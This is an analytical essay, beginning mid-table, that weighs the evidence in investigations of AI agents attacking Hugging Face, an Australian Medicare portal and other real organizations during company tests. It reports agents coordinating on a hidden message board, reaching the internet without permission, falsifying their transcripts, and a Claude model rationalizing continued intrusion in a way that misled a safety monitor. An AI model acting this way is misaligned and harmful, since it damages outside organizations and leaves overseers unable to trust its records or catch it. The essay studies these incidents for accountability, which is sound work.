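| More than 70,000 messages and files | A copy of the message board dated July 20 | That the copy was complete, and that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' messages on the service that hosted it |
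| About 1,200 agents on the board and 700 attackers | Transcripts that OpenAI selected, mostly with a text search | That nobody had redacted the transcripts |
| The agents' motives | The reasoning in the same transcripts | The same |
| The research model's leading role | The same transcripts | What the model was for and how OpenAI had trained it |
| The sequence of events before July 7 | One transcript from June 26 | That METR was missing no critical steps from the following ten days |

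METR tested whether the transcripts were complete by taking a random sample of messages from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. On its second visit, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR could trace only three of 15 sampled messages about Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

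OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR already had some of them. It traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and attributed another six to an agent in the collection. If agents outside the collection had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would include at most one unattributed message only about 4% of the time. The larger collection also changed the findings, because METR did not learn until its third visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying parts of their transcripts.

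This check resembles comparing an operator's receipts with an outside record. The agents wrote the messages, so OpenAI could not easily have anticipated which ones METR would sample. But OpenAI supplied both the board and the transcripts, so if it had removed an agent from both, the check would not have detected the removal. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, and its willingness to hand over the larger collection is evidence against it. The search could also fail to find an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board.

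Hugging Face has a record of the intrusion that OpenAI did not produce. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). METR relied on Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details. Matching each reconstructed event to the transcripts would have been a stronger test of completeness, because an event without a matching transcript would have revealed a missing agent.

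METR also acknowledges that it did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation, its plans for improvement or the full extent of the damage. It did not examine whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It saw no successful attempt by agents to alter the message board before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule out that they had done so.

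It also had too much text for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no specific case of the model lying, but writes that it cannot rule this out. The counts are less vulnerable to this problem than the conclusions about motives, which depend on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning.

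### What OpenAI saw in May

In its report, OpenAI admits that its staff had noticed problems with the agents' behavior before the attack, which METR could not have learned from its own material. Around May 26, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were again using such a board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Heavy agent activity contributed to an outage on July 4, after which OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and cleared the board. It resumed the tests on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day.

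An admission against interest is a statement that harms whoever makes it. This one makes OpenAI look careless and could help the people suing the company over the attack. OpenAI had little reason to invent it, so it is stronger evidence than an assurance.

Hypothetical numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 30% of companies that had missed such a warning would admit it, and 1% of companies that had not missed one would mistakenly say they had. The admission then has a likelihood ratio of 30, which would raise a reader's confidence from 50% to about 97%, even though most companies that had missed a warning would not admit it. Now suppose 95% of companies would say their new monitoring would have caught the attack if that were true, and 60% would say so if it were false. The likelihood ratio of that statement is about 1.6, which would raise confidence from 50% to only about 61%.

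OpenAI states that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be right, but METR did not test it. OpenAI also used lessons from the incident to improve the monitors for its retrospective review. If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success on this incident is weak evidence that it would detect a different one.

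A single statement can contain both an admission and an assurance. OpenAI says that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to" the leaders responsible for responding to incidents in early July. This admits a failure of communication but defends those leaders against the charge that they knew and did nothing. It is consistent with the June alert if the staff on call did not pass on what they had found, much as the FAA's test pilots knew of Boeing's redesign while other offices did not. But readers have only OpenAI's word that the leaders were unaware, and should give that claim less weight than the fact that somebody knew.

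OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it published the same day, it writes that they "should have". Only the second wording accepts fault. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew a harsher conclusion from the technical report, that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warnings.

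Alarming statements can also serve a company's interest. OpenAI describes its models as powerful and persistent enough to find security weaknesses across several computer systems. This description also advertises the models' abilities, so it should count for less than the admission about May.

### Forced, selective and late disclosure

OpenAI's admission that its agents had attacked Hugging Face was less voluntary than its admission about May. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. When the two companies shared their findings on July 20, Hugging Face's investigation had already found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day, but Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

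A forced admission is good evidence of the fact admitted but poor evidence of the company's general honesty, because even a dishonest company would confess if it expected exposure. Few people outside OpenAI knew about the warnings in May, so disclosing them is better evidence of its candor, though OpenAI may have expected an employee to reveal them.

An admission also gives little assurance that the company left nothing else out. Suppose again that companies admit an embarrassing warning 30% of the time. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance of a further warning, finding no mention of one should lower that only to about 41%. OpenAI's account of May leaves obvious questions open, such as whom the internal team told and why nobody stopped the training run. METR could not pursue them because OpenAI had set June 26 as the start of METR's inquiry.

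The Medicare breach shows how much can be missing from an otherwise candid report. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

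OpenAI published its technical report between those dates and did not mention the breach. The report covered a different attack, so the omission does not make anything in it false. But a reader in August would have been wrong to infer from OpenAI's frankness about Hugging Face that it had disclosed every serious incident.

How badly the delay reflects on OpenAI depends on when it discovered the breach. If it knew in June, it left the Australian government uninformed for about three months, during which officials could have looked for damage themselves. If it discovered the breach only in September, it was not concealing anything when it stayed silent in August, but it had failed to examine its agents' activity soon enough. Either way, Australian officials could not have relied on OpenAI's silence as evidence that their systems were safe.

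### Anthropic's mistaken test description

In some of its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic sincerely but wrongly told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, when the connection was actually open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests. Neither company had noticed the error.

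Anthropic discovered the error after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to reread its own transcripts. It began the review on July 23, searched 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents by the next day. In these incidents, the earliest of which occurred in April, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, four runs attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was still running its own investigation.

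The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic could therefore have kept quiet with less risk than OpenAI, whose victim had already gone public, so Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor. But this candor did not make its prompts accurate. Anthropic would have written "no internet access" whether the connection was open or closed, because nobody had checked. The statement was evidence of how Anthropic intended to set up the test environment, but with a likelihood ratio of 1, it was no evidence of whether a given environment was actually set up that way.

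A program inside the environment could have tried to reach several outside addresses before each run. This simple measurement would have been far more informative, because its results would have depended on the actual connection. Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every route to the internet and monitoring during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic's July account honestly reported the three incidents the company had found, but its search had been incomplete. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that this first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. It found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

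Anthropic also withdrew much of its explanation. In July it had written that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. Its main evidence for the models' belief was what they had written in their chains of thought. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

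Anthropic based this view on experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on what the model did, even when it acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and was reckless about the consequences. This conclusion is less flattering than the one Anthropic published in July, which makes it more credible, and it rests on better evidence.

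The model's account of itself could also mislead an automated check. Anthropic later ran its new monitors on the transcripts to test whether they would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor was meant to be the Verifier, but it relied on the Attester's description of the facts it was supposed to judge.

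Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, though a Claude model could make the same error as the monitor when it reads another Claude model's reasoning.

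METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, whereas METR spent six days at OpenAI. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. METR could use that access to check for itself which tests were connected to the internet.
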